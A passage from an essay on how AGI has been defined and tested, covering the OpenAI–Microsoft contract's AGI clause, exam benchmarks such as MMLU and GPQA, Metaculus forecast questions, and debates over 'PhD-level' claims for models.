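### From an expert panel to fixed dates

Under the restructuring deal of October 2025, OpenAI can still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel must now verify the declaration (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's announcement named no panel members and gave no definition of AGI for them to apply.

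The deal also made the panel's verdict less important, because Microsoft's rights to models and products would now continue after AGI. The panel would still have decided how long Microsoft received a share of OpenAI's revenue, and could have cut short Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods. In February 2026, when OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, the two companies issued a joint statement to reassure people that nothing had changed, including that "AGI definition and processes are unchanged" (OpenAI, 2026).

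Two months later they amended the contract. The table compares the terms the companies announced in October with those they announced on 27 April 2026.

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models made after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusive rights for Microsoft | Until AGI | Ended |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
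| Microsoft's access to research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
| Who decides whether AGI exists | OpenAI declares it and the panel verifies | Not mentioned |

Microsoft's April 2026 announcement does not contain the term AGI. Its closest reference is a statement that OpenAI's revenue payments will continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison inferred from this phrase that the AGI clause no longer applied, and The Decoder reported outright that it was gone.

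Microsoft's licence and OpenAI's payments to it now end on fixed dates, and Microsoft's exclusivity, which was to last until AGI, has ended. The announcement leaves open whether a verified AGI would still end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's research methods before 2030. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report for the year to June, says the companies extended the partnership in October 2025 and April 2026. Its overview describes continuing payments and rights to OpenAI's technology without mentioning any AGI condition. Going by these statements, a declaration of AGI would no longer change which models Microsoft may sell or how much OpenAI pays it.

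### How Altman's use of the term changed

Outside the contract, OpenAI has used more than one definition. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", a phrase Altman had also used in a 2023 essay, *Planning for AGI and beyond*. Unlike the charter's definition, this one mentions neither autonomy nor work. In a court filing against Musk, OpenAI (2025) described AGI as artificial intelligence "with the ability to outperform humans", without specifying at which tasks.

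Altman's statements became more confident about building AGI but less definite about what it was. In the January 2025 essay *Reflections*, he wrote that OpenAI was now confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". A month later, in *Three Observations*, he called AGI "a weakly defined term" and described it as a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields. That is a lower standard than the charter's, because the system only has to match humans, not outperform them, and many fields may not cover most work. Altman added a footnote saying he did not intend to alter or interpret the definitions in the agreement with Microsoft. He thought the footnote silly, but it was a sensible precaution because so much depended on how the word was defined.

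In August 2025, a few days after OpenAI released GPT-5, Altman told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term". He said that companies and people define it differently, and that defining it as doing a large share of the world's work is a problem because work keeps changing. He thought the continuing growth in what models can do mattered more than the label. OpenAI had by then drawn up a five-level scale for tracking progress.

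The point about work is sound and applies directly to OpenAI's charter. It was also convenient for OpenAI, which then didn't have to show whether its new model met its own definition. When Altman made the remark, Microsoft's rights still depended on the term he was playing down.

Altman's emphasis has continued to shift. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) found that the principles he published in April 2026 focused less on a future AGI than the charter had, and more on present political questions. The principles still mention working with "other AGI efforts", however.

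### Whether definitions serve the people who write them

Some critics think the term is this flexible on purpose. In *The Myth of AGI*, a June 2025 essay for Tech Policy Press, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender argued that claims about AGI are a cover for abandoning the current social contract. In their view, promising a machine that will eventually solve everything draws money and attention away from science and public services that would help people now. A vague goal suits this purpose because nobody can show that a company has failed to reach it.

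Borhane Blili-Hamelin, Leif Hancox-Li and Andrew Smart made a different criticism in *Unsocial Intelligence*, a paper for the 2024 AAAI/ACM conference on AI, Ethics, and Society. They compared definitions of AGI and found that the definitions rest on incompatible values, which are often presented as technical matters. They argue that choosing what a machine should be able to do involves political choices about which abilities and whose lives count, so they want a wider public to take part. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines AGI by economically valuable work, which gives weight to whatever the market pays for. A society that cared more about raising children or looking after the old might have chosen another measure.

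The Microsoft contract supports part of this criticism. Its profit threshold shows that the two companies were willing to adjust the meaning of AGI to fit their investors' returns. But it does not show that they invented the idea for that purpose, since Gubrud and Nilsson had proposed similar standards long before OpenAI existed. The definition also did not consistently favor one company. OpenAI and Microsoft wanted opposite answers about whether AGI had been reached, so they fought over who would decide.

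People who find the term useful can also reply that a goal need not be precise. MIRI made this point in *What is AGI?*, noting that researchers have often done good work on things they could not define exactly, such as numbers and self-driving cars. An engineer could improve a self-driving car for years without settling whether it still counts as self-driving when a person takes over in heavy snow. Similarly, a laboratory trying to build systems that can do more kinds of work can tell whether it is making progress without knowing exactly where AGI begins.

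Courts can apply a vague contract term such as "reasonable care" because they have thousands of earlier cases to compare with. An AGI panel would have had none, and its verdict would have ended a stream of payments on a particular day. In explaining the April amendment, Microsoft cited "greater predictability", and a fixed date is easier to plan around than a dispute about the meaning of "most".

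## Expert exams as a proposed test: from Feigenbaum to forecasting questions

An exam gives a mark on questions whose answers somebody already knows. An AGI panel would have found it hard to reach a verdict of that kind. Long before language models could sit exams, researchers suggested that a machine should prove its intelligence against specialists in their own subject.

Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford University had worked since 1965 on expert systems, programs that rival specialists in a narrow area by drawing on a large store of encoded knowledge. In *Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence*, Feigenbaum (2003) admired Turing's test but thought it made the judge combine too many abilities into one verdict. A machine that matched Einstein at devising physical theories would fail if it handled ordinary language badly. It would also need a huge store of everyday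 knowledge, because ordinary conversation can turn to anything people do or care about. He thought computer scientists were much better at building reasoning processes than such stores, and proposed testing depth instead of breadth.

In the Feigenbaum test, the organisers choose three fields of science, engineering or medicine, such as astrophysics, computer science and molecular biology. In each field, the computer plays against a member of the US National Academies, which elect the country's leading scientists. A second member from that field acts as judge and questions both players without knowing which is which, setting problems and asking for explanations and theories as one might with a colleague. The organisers can repeat the game with new pairs of members for more reliable statistics, and can let everyone keep to technical jargon so that skill with everyday language does not affect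 the result. The computer passes if the judge in at least one field cannot reliably tell it from the human.

A program that knew only molecular biology could pass Feigenbaum's test. He called expert systems "partially intelligent" and offered the test as a challenge for researchers, without claiming that it defined general intelligence. Oddly, as in Turing's game, the computer also has to resemble the human it is compared with, in this case an expert. Feigenbaum noted that a machine far beyond any human would be easy to pick out, since it would offer theories and solutions that nobody had reached.

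Feigenbaum's test was meant to examine reasoning, but he expected a winner to owe its performance largely to knowledge of its field. In a medical emergency, he wrote, he would want colleagues to rush him to Stanford's medical school and not to its mathematics department, even though the department had some of the most powerful reasoners in the world. Restricting the test to a few fields limited the necessary knowledge to an amount that engineers might manage. Language models later acquired broad knowledge more easily than he expected, by training on enormous amounts of text, and GPT-4.5 passed a version of Turing's game in 2025.

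Feigenbaum also proposed a way to prepare a program for the test. People would encode a beginner's knowledge of a subject by hand, and the program would then read more advanced textbooks. Human help could account for at most a tenth of the resulting knowledge base. Researchers would measure progress by whether the program performed like someone finishing a college major, then a master's degree, then a PhD, with elite performance as the eventual goal. Afterwards, the program would keep up with new research and retake the test every two years.

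### From the degree course to the final paper

In 2012 Goertzel proposed a test centred on learning. In his "robot college student test", which MIRI quotes, a robot has to enrol at a human university, take classes "in the same way as humans" and get its degree. MIRI guessed that this would be harder than making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen but easier than passing Nilsson's employment test. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) includes it in a list of possible tests, while noting that no test is generally accepted.

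Students on a degree course have to do much that an exam doesn't test. They have to follow lectures, ask for help, share a laboratory bench, improve after a low mark on an essay, and remember in their third year what they learned in their first. Final exams can certify all this learning because the university has a fair idea of what an eighteen-year-old knows on arrival.

That assumption fails for a language model trained on the textbooks, because it could earn the degree without learning anything in class. Goertzel's test would now need courses on material that wasn't in the model's training data. The test is also too strict as a minimum for general intelligence, since plenty of intelligent people have no degree.

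Later exam benchmarks tested systems on exam questions without requiring them to study a course first. The best known is Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in September 2020. It contains nearly 16,000 four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics and US history to virology and professional law. Students collected the questions from free online sources, including practice material for medical licensing and graduate admissions, so some of them could easily have been in a model's training data.

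MMLU was designed to measure what a model had learned from its training text. But the score does not measure how much text the model needed, and the model sees at most a few example questions before answering.

Random guessing earns 25%. When the test was released, the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9%, while non-specialists recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk averaged 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert-level performance at about 89.8%, using the 95th-percentile score where a real exam had published its results and educated guesses elsewhere. The estimate describes an imaginary panel of very strong candidates, each answering only in their own subject. GPT-3 scored higher than the recruits but far below the panel's estimated score, so even in 2020, whether it outperformed people depended on which people it was compared with.

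Scores then rose faster than forecasters expected. According to *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025*, a page on the forecasting platform Metaculus, the best result in June 2022 was 67.5%, well outside the range that professional forecasters had thought likely. Another question in the series, *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset*, had a final result of 86.4%, the score OpenAI reported for GPT-4 in 2023.

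By 2024 the best models were scoring around 90% on MMLU, close to saturation. Some of the remaining shortfall came from the test itself. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) estimated that about 6.5% of the questions contained errors. Researchers moved on to harder tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

### Exam scores in the Metaculus questions

Forecasters need a definition that somebody can check on a particular day, and exam scores are easy to check. Two long-running questions on Metaculus use them as one condition among several. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) uses conditions that a typical college-educated person could easily meet, while *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020) uses harder ones.

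| | Weaker question | Stronger question |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for chatbots | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to expose the machine |
| Exam | 75th percentile on SAT mathematics, working from images of the pages | At least 75% in every MMLU subject and 90% on average |
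| Language or coding | 90% on Winograd schemas | 90% on interview-level problems in the coding benchmark APPS, with one attempt each |
| Game or robotics | Exploring all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assembling a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions |

A Winograd schema tests whether a system can tell what a pronoun refers to. In "the sofa would not go through the door because it was too wide", "it" means the sofa, but if "wide" becomes "narrow", "it" means the door.

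In both questions, a single unified system must meet every condition. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction-market copy of the stronger question, explains that the system should be able to discuss its exam answers or report on its progress with the model car. The requirement excludes a bundle of separate programs like MIRI's "Kludge AI".

In a February 2026 post, Wharton School professor Ethan Mollick considered three of the weaker question's four conditions met, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game.

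This count is generous because it combines results from three models. GPT-3's best published score on the original Winograd schemas was just under 90%, so a later model probably deserves credit for that condition. The Turing condition is also debatable, because GPT-4.5's five-minute games may not resemble the Loebner contest closely enough. Before that result, the Metaculus question *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* closed with forecasters putting the chance at 60%.

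Judged by score alone, the SAT condition is the easiest to accept as met. The 75th percentile was a score of 600 in 2016, and OpenAI reported 700 for GPT-4. But the question also requires that the training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams, which is hard to verify for a model trained on much of the web. The Atari game, which Mollick considered still unmet, tests learning most directly because the system has to master the game within a fixed amount of practice.

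Average MMLU scores have passed 90%, but the MMLU condition in the stronger question may still be hard to meet. Metaculus' *When will AI achieve competency on multi-choice questions across diverse fields* (2020), a separate question on MMLU, was still open in August 2025. A likely obstacle is the minimum of 75% in every subject. Gema and colleagues found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked, though an error in a question does not always change its answer. If the answer key were wrong for 30 questions in 100, a flawless virologist would score 70% and fail. Some subjects have only about 100 questions, so chance also matters. A system that gets 80% of such questions right in the long run would score below 75% on a set of 100 about 9% of the time.

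Current models can probably meet the coding condition, although developers now seldom report APPS scores. The Turing test and the model car are much further from what an exam measures. The Turing test lasts two hours with determined judges, far longer than the five-minute test GPT-4.5 passed, and assembling the car requires a robot.

The stronger question could still close without a public demonstration of all four. According to Manifold, it can close if the developers make a confident and credible statement that their system can meet the conditions, or by a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts. The author has since called the definition out of date and written a replacement without an exam. It uses only a two-hour Turing test in which the judges and the human players are all experts on the weaknesses of AI.

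Metaculus still listed both questions as open in the second half of 2026, with median forecasts of 3 September 2027 for the weaker question and 8 November 2030 for the stronger. The forecast for Anthony's weaker question had barely moved since October 2025, when it was 17 October 2027. The forecast for the stronger question had gone from April 2030 in February 2025, as Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) shows, to October 2033 on Barnett's question page that autumn, and then back to 2030.

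These are forecasts of when a system will meet particular conditions, and a different definition can give a very different date. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on scoring AGI predictions, describes a definition without an exam. LEAP, a panel of experts and experienced forecasters, defines AGI as outperforming the top 10% of experts in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. In spring 2026 the panel's median date was 2050. Some of the twenty-year gap may come from who was forecasting, but a system could meet every condition on Metaculus and still fall well short of LEAP's definition.

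### What a pass can prove

Exams appealed to researchers partly because they are easy to mark. A computer compares the model's chosen letter with the key, and two laboratories marking the same answers get the same score. GDPval depends on professionals' judgements, which are slow and sometimes conflict. Feigenbaum's test would need the time of some of the country's busiest scientists.

Exams made for people also come with human baselines. A tester who gives a model the SAT can compare its score with those of students who took the same test, without recruiting anyone. MMLU used guesses where human scores were missing.

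The other attraction of exams was their breadth. As with a wide range of jobs, a trick that works in one subject is unlikely to work in the rest. Still, the 57 subjects of MMLU all call for the same activity, reading a short text and choosing an option. Similarly, the written part of a lorry driver's test can cover road law, brakes and loading without testing whether the candidate can drive.

How much these advantages matter depends on whether passing an exam is treated as evidence of AGI, a necessary condition for it, or a sufficient one.

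A result is a sign if an AGI would be more likely to produce it than a lesser system would. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that a new system is an AGI. An AGI would pass the exam 95% of the time and a lesser system 30% of the time. After a pass, the probability rises to

0.10 × 0.95 / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.30) ≈ 26%.

If developers then learn to build lesser systems that pass 90% of the time, the same pass leaves the probability at about 10.5%, almost where it started. Those systems might pass because they reason better in a limited range of tasks or because the answers were in their training data. Exams could therefore be a reasonable sign of general intelligence in 2020, when language models failed them badly, and a much poorer one a few years later, even though the exams had become no easier for people.

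The Metaculus questions treat exams as a necessary condition, so failing one rules a system out. This is reasonable for a definition that demands expertise in many fields, but it makes little sense for one based on ordinary human ability, because the people who averaged 34.5% on MMLU were generally intelligent by any normal standard. The stronger question requires only that some people can meet each condition, and it is doubtful that any one person could score 75% in all 57 subjects without looking things up.

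The most ambitious use of an exam is as a sufficient test, where a pass would establish AGI whatever else the system could or could not do. The history of AI gives little support for this use. Feigenbaum recalls that in the late 1950s, Herbert Gelernter's geometry program did better on a standardised test than any of the thousands of high-school students who took it, though it could only prove theorems in plane geometry. MMLU covers far more subjects, but its lead author, Hendrycks, did not settle on exams as the definition of AGI. He later co-wrote *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which tests AI systems with the batteries that psychologists use to measure people's cognitive abilities.

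## The "PhD-level" claim: OpenAI's second stage, GPQA and GPT-5

In the summer of 2024, OpenAI began to describe its progress by academic degree. Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer, told an audience at Dartmouth's engineering school in June that GPT-3 had the intelligence of a toddler and GPT-4 that of a smart high-school student. She expected "PhD-level intelligence for specific tasks" within a couple of years. Pressed for a date, she replied "A year and a half, let's say", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO says AI could reach PhD level in certain fields*. That meant about the end of 2025.

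Murati's scale was a loose comparison. GPT-3 had already outscored adult recruits on MMLU, which no toddler could do, but it could not learn other things that toddlers learn, such as how to hold a spoon. Murati was also predicting expert ability at some things, not AGI. *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Th'12 Shares Optimism for AI's Future* (Golec, 2024), the engineering school's report of the event, kept the words "for specific tasks" in her forecast.

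A month later, OpenAI showed its employees five levels for tracking its progress towards AI that can outperform people. The table combines the descriptions in Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward 'human-level' problem solving* with the names in Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI*.

| Level | Name | What the AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbots | Converse in ordinary language |
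| 2 | Reasoners | Solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools |
| 3 | Agents | Act on a user's behalf for several days |
| 4 | Innovators | Help to invent things |
| 5 | Organizations | Do the work of an organisation |

OpenAI's executives told staff that the company was at level 1 and close to level 2. They called the scale a work in progress.

Doctoral ability was therefore an early stage, with three more above it. The terms "basic" and "no tools" made that stage more modest still, since a working chemist has software, reference books and colleagues. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, pointed out that AGI is not on the list, so a reader cannot tell whether it arrives at level 4, level 5 or later. It can hardly arrive at level 2, because OpenAI's charter requires AGI to be highly autonomous, and autonomy begins only with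 the agents at level 3.

The order of the levels is also doubtful. Many people without a doctorate can work unsupervised for a week, and a removal firm can run well without employing anyone who has one. Axios worried that OpenAI was only replacing one vague phrase with another, because the company's document defined level 2 simply as "human-level problem solving".

Elliott (2024), a Dartmouth student, complained in a column for the college newspaper, *OpenAI's Mira Murati has it all wrong*, that nobody on stage had asked Murati to define "PhD-level intelligence". In practice, Elliott wrote, the label apparently meant a better score on a set of 448 multiple-choice questions.

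### How GPQA works

Those 448 questions make up GPQA, short for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A", which David Rein and colleagues released in November 2023. Specialists wrote the questions, which cover biology, physics and chemistry. Each has four options, so guessing scores 25% on average.

"Google-proof" means that a clever outsider cannot simply look up the answer. To check this, the makers gave the questions to other specialists in the same field and to skilled people outside it, who could use the web freely for half an hour or more. Steel.dev, which runs a leaderboard of AI benchmarks, puts the specialists' accuracy at 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes that the makers identified. The outsiders scored 34%.

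One physics question, which Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* reproduces, concerns two quantum states that last 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds. The candidate has to pick an energy difference large enough to tell them apart, from 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁸, 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹¹ electronvolts (eV). A state that lasts for a time τ has an energy that is uncertain by roughly ħ/τ, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ eV·s. For the shorter-lived state, the uncertainty is

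6.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ / 10⁻⁹ ≈ 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ eV.

Only 10⁻⁴ eV is larger, so that is the answer. Answering the question takes one formula and one division, but someone who has never studied quantum mechanics would struggle to find out which formula to use.

Laboratories usually report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, explains that the specialists answered these correctly while at most one of three outsiders did. This selection removes many ambiguous questions, but it also favors questions the specialists got right, so their scores on the subset would overstate how well specialists do in general. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists the human baselines of 65% and 34% beside the Diamond scores, although they come from the full set of questions.

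As with the expert estimate for MMLU, the baseline describes people answering only in their own subject. Suppose a chemist scores 65% in chemistry but only 34% in physics and biology, the same as the outsiders. On a test divided equally among the three subjects, the chemist would average (65 + 34 + 34) / 3, or about 44%. A model that scores 65% in all three subjects has matched a panel of three specialists and is well ahead of any one of them.

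### o1 and the recruited PhDs

OpenAI made its formal comparison with PhDs on 12 September 2024, when it released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The company recruited its own experts with doctorates to answer the Diamond questions. They scored just under 70%, according to a news report that Human Progress quotes. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives the models' scores by subject, with one attempt per question.

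| | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 59.5% | 89.4% | 92.8% |
| Chemistry | 40.2% | 59.9% | 64.7% |
| Biology | 61.6% | 65.9% | 69.2% |
| All questions | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |

o1's lead over the experts came from physics. In chemistry and biology it scored below the experts' overall average, and without separate scores for the human chemists and biologists, nobody can tell whether it beat them.

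OpenAI said that o1 exceeded "human PhD-level accuracy" on this benchmark. It added that this did not make the model more capable than a PhD in every respect, only better at solving some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve. OpenAI mentioned neither AGI nor the five levels in the announcement.

Even that claim rested on a lead close to the margin of error. Vals AI measured o1 at 73.2%. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPQA* page gives the expert baseline as 69.7%, though it credits the figure to the benchmark's original paper. With 198 questions, the standard error of a score around 73% is about three points, so a lead of 3.5 points could easily be luck, and it would have been safer to say that o1 had matched the experts.

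Some scientists did find o1 more useful. Andrew White, a chemist at the non-profit FutureHouse, said he had been disappointed that chatbots had not become better at helping with scientific tasks since GPT-4, and that o1 changed this, according to a report quoted by Human Progress.

### From 39% to saturation

Later models made the argument about o1's margin irrelevant. The 39% for GPT-4 in this table dates from GPQA's release. OpenAI tested its own models from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 Pro, Vals AI tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Artificial Analysis tested GPT-6 Astra.

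| Model | Released | GPQA score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 39% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 50.6% |
| o1 | September 2024 | 77.3% |
| GPT-5 pro | August 2025 | 88.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 93.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | February 2026 | 95.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | 96.3% |

Gemini's 95.5% means it got nine of the 198 questions wrong. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) called GPQA "clearly saturated" in May, and Vals AI has stopped running it on new models.

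The expert baseline had stopped distinguishing between models well before that. Of the 138 entries on Vals AI's final leaderboard, 96 score above the experts' 69.7%. They include GPT-5.4 Nano, a cheap model that scored 77.5%, slightly higher than the o1 score that made news. If "PhD-level" means beating OpenAI's recruits on this test, most of the models Vals AI tested now qualify.

Test conditions can still determine whether a model scores above or below the experts. The UK AI Security Institute scored GPT-5.1 at 65.2% in December 2025, below the experts, while Vals AI scored it at 86.6%. In the institute's run, GPT-5.1 took about two minutes to answer all the questions, compared with 70 minutes for Gemini 3 Pro, so it probably did little reasoning before answering.

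### Treating good answers as AGI

Nobody at OpenAI presented a GPQA score as proof of AGI. The economist Tyler Cowen came closest to accepting expert answers as sufficient. On 16 April 2025, the day OpenAI released its o3 model, he wrote "I think it is AGI, seriously" in Marginal Revolution's *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* (2025). He invited readers to ask the model lots of questions and then consider how much smarter they had expected AGI to be. He dismissed benchmarks with "blah blah blah" and said he knew AGI when he saw it.

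In a follow-up on Marginal Revolution, *A note on o3 and AGI* (2025), Cowen gave examples of his questions, including why early paintings by David Burliuk sell for more than late ones and how Donald Trump's trade policy would affect Knoxville, Tennessee. He thought o3 answered better than human experts, including a man at the centre of the Burliuk market. He admitted that simple questions could still trick it, and he no longer insisted on the term AGI. In *OpenAI’s o3 and Tyler Cowen’s Misguided AGI Fantasy* (2025), Marcus called Cowen's argument "half-assed".

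Cowen's questions are better than GPQA's in one way, because they have no answer key and call for judgement. But they all test the same activity, writing a few paragraphs in reply to a short question. Six months later GPT-5, a stronger model than o3, completed only 1.7% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. If AGI has to include the ability to do such work, impressive answers to short questions are not enough to show that a model has reached it.

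OpenAI made bolder claims when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Sam Altman told journalists that using it "really feels like talking to a PhD-level expert in any topic", as Fortune (2025) reported. At the launch he went further and called it "a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything". Murati had spoken only of "specific tasks", and the claim for o1 had been based on its accuracy on a set of problems rather than the experience of talking to it.

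OpenAI was more restrained in writing. Its *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) uses the phrase only in a passage about making the model less flattering, where it compares GPT-5 to "a helpful friend with PhD‑level intelligence". The comparison is advertising copy about the model's manner and is not tied to any test.

Altman called GPT-5 a "significant step" toward AGI, but told reporters that it fell short of AGI partly because it could not learn continuously, according to Semafor. His reason is close to Goertzel's emphasis on learning. It also implies that a system could be an expert in every topic and still not be an AGI.

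### Objections to the label

In September 2025 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of OpenAI's competitor Google DeepMind, said it was "nonsense" to call current systems PhD intelligences. Tangermann reports in *CEO of DeepMind Points Out the Obvious* that Hassabis accepted they had some PhD-level capabilities, which is roughly what OpenAI had said about o1. But he said they could still make mistakes in high-school maths and simple counting if someone phrased a question in a certain way. He also thought they lacked a great scientist's ability to notice a pattern in one subject and apply it in another.

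Simple mistakes matter here because people expect anyone with a doctorate to get easy things right. A physicist who can calculate the lifetime of a quantum state can also count the chairs in a room, so nobody thinks to check. A model that can do the calculation may still miscount the chairs, and calling it "PhD-level" encourages people to trust it with both.

NDTV's *AI Can Win Math Gold But Miss Easy Sums* reports that Hassabis still had this complaint in February 2026, when he said that AI could win gold medals in mathematics yet miss easy sums. In May, Epoch AI found that GPT-5.5 Pro regularly failed one question from a set of school maths problems, though people get it wrong too, and that some models recommended walking to a nearby car wash to get the car cleaned. But such failures were becoming harder to find, and Epoch expected models to catch many of them on their own in longer work.

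Experts also know when they don't know an answer, but GPQA cannot test this because a wrong guess scores the same as a blank. According to a University of Edinburgh article, GPT-5 has no idea whether what it says is accurate. OpenAI had tested something similar by deleting the pictures from questions about images. Its o3 model gave confident answers about the missing pictures 86.7% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 9% of the time. That is a large improvement, but the rate would still be too high for a human expert.

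In Computational Complexity's *What is "PhD-Level Intelligence"?* (2025), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow proposed a testable meaning for the label: "the ability to understand a (well-presented) research paper or talk in the field". He dismissed knowing facts, since anyone can look them up. Many doctoral programmes already test this kind of understanding by giving students a list of papers and then asking questions about them in an oral exam.

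Fortnow gave GPT-5 a small version of the exam. He chose two recent papers on Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest route through a network. One showed that the algorithm is optimal and the other that it is not, so a candidate had to explain how both could be right. GPT-5's answers were more technical than he wanted, but he thought it would probably have passed.

This is a better standard than GPQA because the examiner can follow up a vague answer and use papers that appeared after the model's training ended. However, two papers and one examiner are not much evidence. A commenter on the post raised the deeper objection that oral exams work on people because people cannot remember a lot of material without understanding it. An examiner of an AI system has to ask questions whose answers are not in the papers.

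Universities award doctorates for original research, so passing the oral exam is not enough. Fortnow wrote in 2025 that language models had mostly not got as far as original research, and that he had never got one to make real progress on an open problem. Another commenter thought GPT-5 was as insightful as a good student in a half-hour conversation, but could not stay with one problem for the months it takes to write a paper.

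OpenAI's own figures showed a similar gap. In December 2025 it published FrontierScience, a benchmark with 60 research tasks and a separate set of short-answer questions in the style of science olympiads. Scientists wrote the research tasks to resemble steps in their own work, and a solution needed at least 7 points out of 10 to pass. OpenAI's *Evaluating AI’s ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 scored 92% on GPQA and 77% on the olympiad questions, but only 25% on the research tasks.

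The 25% is hard to interpret because OpenAI gave no score for human scientists and had discarded some tasks that its own models could solve. Murati's deadline for PhD-level intelligence in specific tasks was December 2025. OpenAI had met it more than a year early by the GPQA standard, but its best model still usually failed on research tasks. OpenAI added that the most important benchmark would be the new discoveries AI helps make.

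### Research results in 2026

AI has since made such discoveries in mathematics. The most famous is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open for 167 years. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that it was one of several results AI systems helped produce within ten days in November 2026. Others included proofs in complexity theory and resolutions of a series of combinatorial conjectures, some of which a 16-year-old student settled with an AI pipeline on her laptop.

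Fortnow's remark about original research was fair when he wrote it, but fourteen months later it no longer holds for mathematics. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis far exceeds what any university requires of a doctoral student.

VentureBeat notes that people still chose the problems, supplied the initial strategies and had to interpret the results. This is a weak objection to the "PhD-level" label, since many doctoral students get their topic and first ideas from a supervisor, but a stronger one to calling the systems independent scientists. The results also do not extend to everything a doctorate can involve. A computer can check a proof, but a doctoral student in chemistry may spend years getting a reaction to work in the laboratory.

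"PhD-level" therefore now understates what AI can do in mathematics, though it may still overstate what AI can do elsewhere. In the month of the Riemann proof, Epoch tried models on its own office work, and none met its standard for an employee.

### Deriving relativity from the physics of 1911

Hassabis has proposed a much harder test than a doctorate. Developers would train an AI system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as Einstein did in 1915. He described this "Einstein test" at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that he defines AGI as a system with "the full range of cognitive abilities that humans possess". Einstein was human, so a system that could not do what he did would not meet that definition.

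The cut-off date deals with contamination. Today's models have read many explanations of general relativity, so they could reproduce the theory without discovering anything. But far less text survives from before 1911 than a modern model trains on, so a model might fail because it had too little training text rather than because it lacked creativity. The developers would also have to remove all later material, such as a modern preface in the scan of an old physics book. Spektrum's *Grenzen des maschinellen Entdeckens* reports that researchers have begun to study whether models trained only on historical knowledge can retrace great discoveries.

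The test is an extremely strict requirement for AGI. Almost none of the physicists alive in 1911 could have passed it, though all of them were generally intelligent. Passing would be excellent evidence of scientific creativity, but it would not show that the system could also run a call centre or notice a malformed 3D model.

Zahavy, a Google DeepMind researcher, argues in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that language models could not pass. He divides discovery into three kinds of inference: induction finds general rules in many observations, deduction works out what follows from given premises, and abduction invents a new explanation. Einstein had too few observations to find his theory by induction, and he could not deduce its axioms because deduction starts from axioms. Zahavy thinks that a modern model could plausibly do the rest of the work if given those axioms, but that it has no mechanism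 for the "jump" that produced them.

The Riemann proof does not refute this argument, because the hypothesis had been stated in 1859 and only needed to be proved. It does weaken the broader charge that models only repeat what they have read. In September 2025, Hassabis expected AGI in five to ten years, after "one or two missing breakthroughs". Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that in 2026 Hassabis shortened this to two to three years, though he still proposed the Einstein test.

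Of the November results, a candidate framework for quantum gravity is closest to what Hassabis has in mind. It would reconcile Einstein's general relativity with quantum mechanics. A computer cannot verify it the way it can verify a proof. Physicists will have to find a prediction that distinguishes it from its rivals and test it, as astronomers tested general relativity by measuring starlight during the 1919 eclipse.

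## Humanity's Last Exam: a harder exam whose authors denied it tests for AGI

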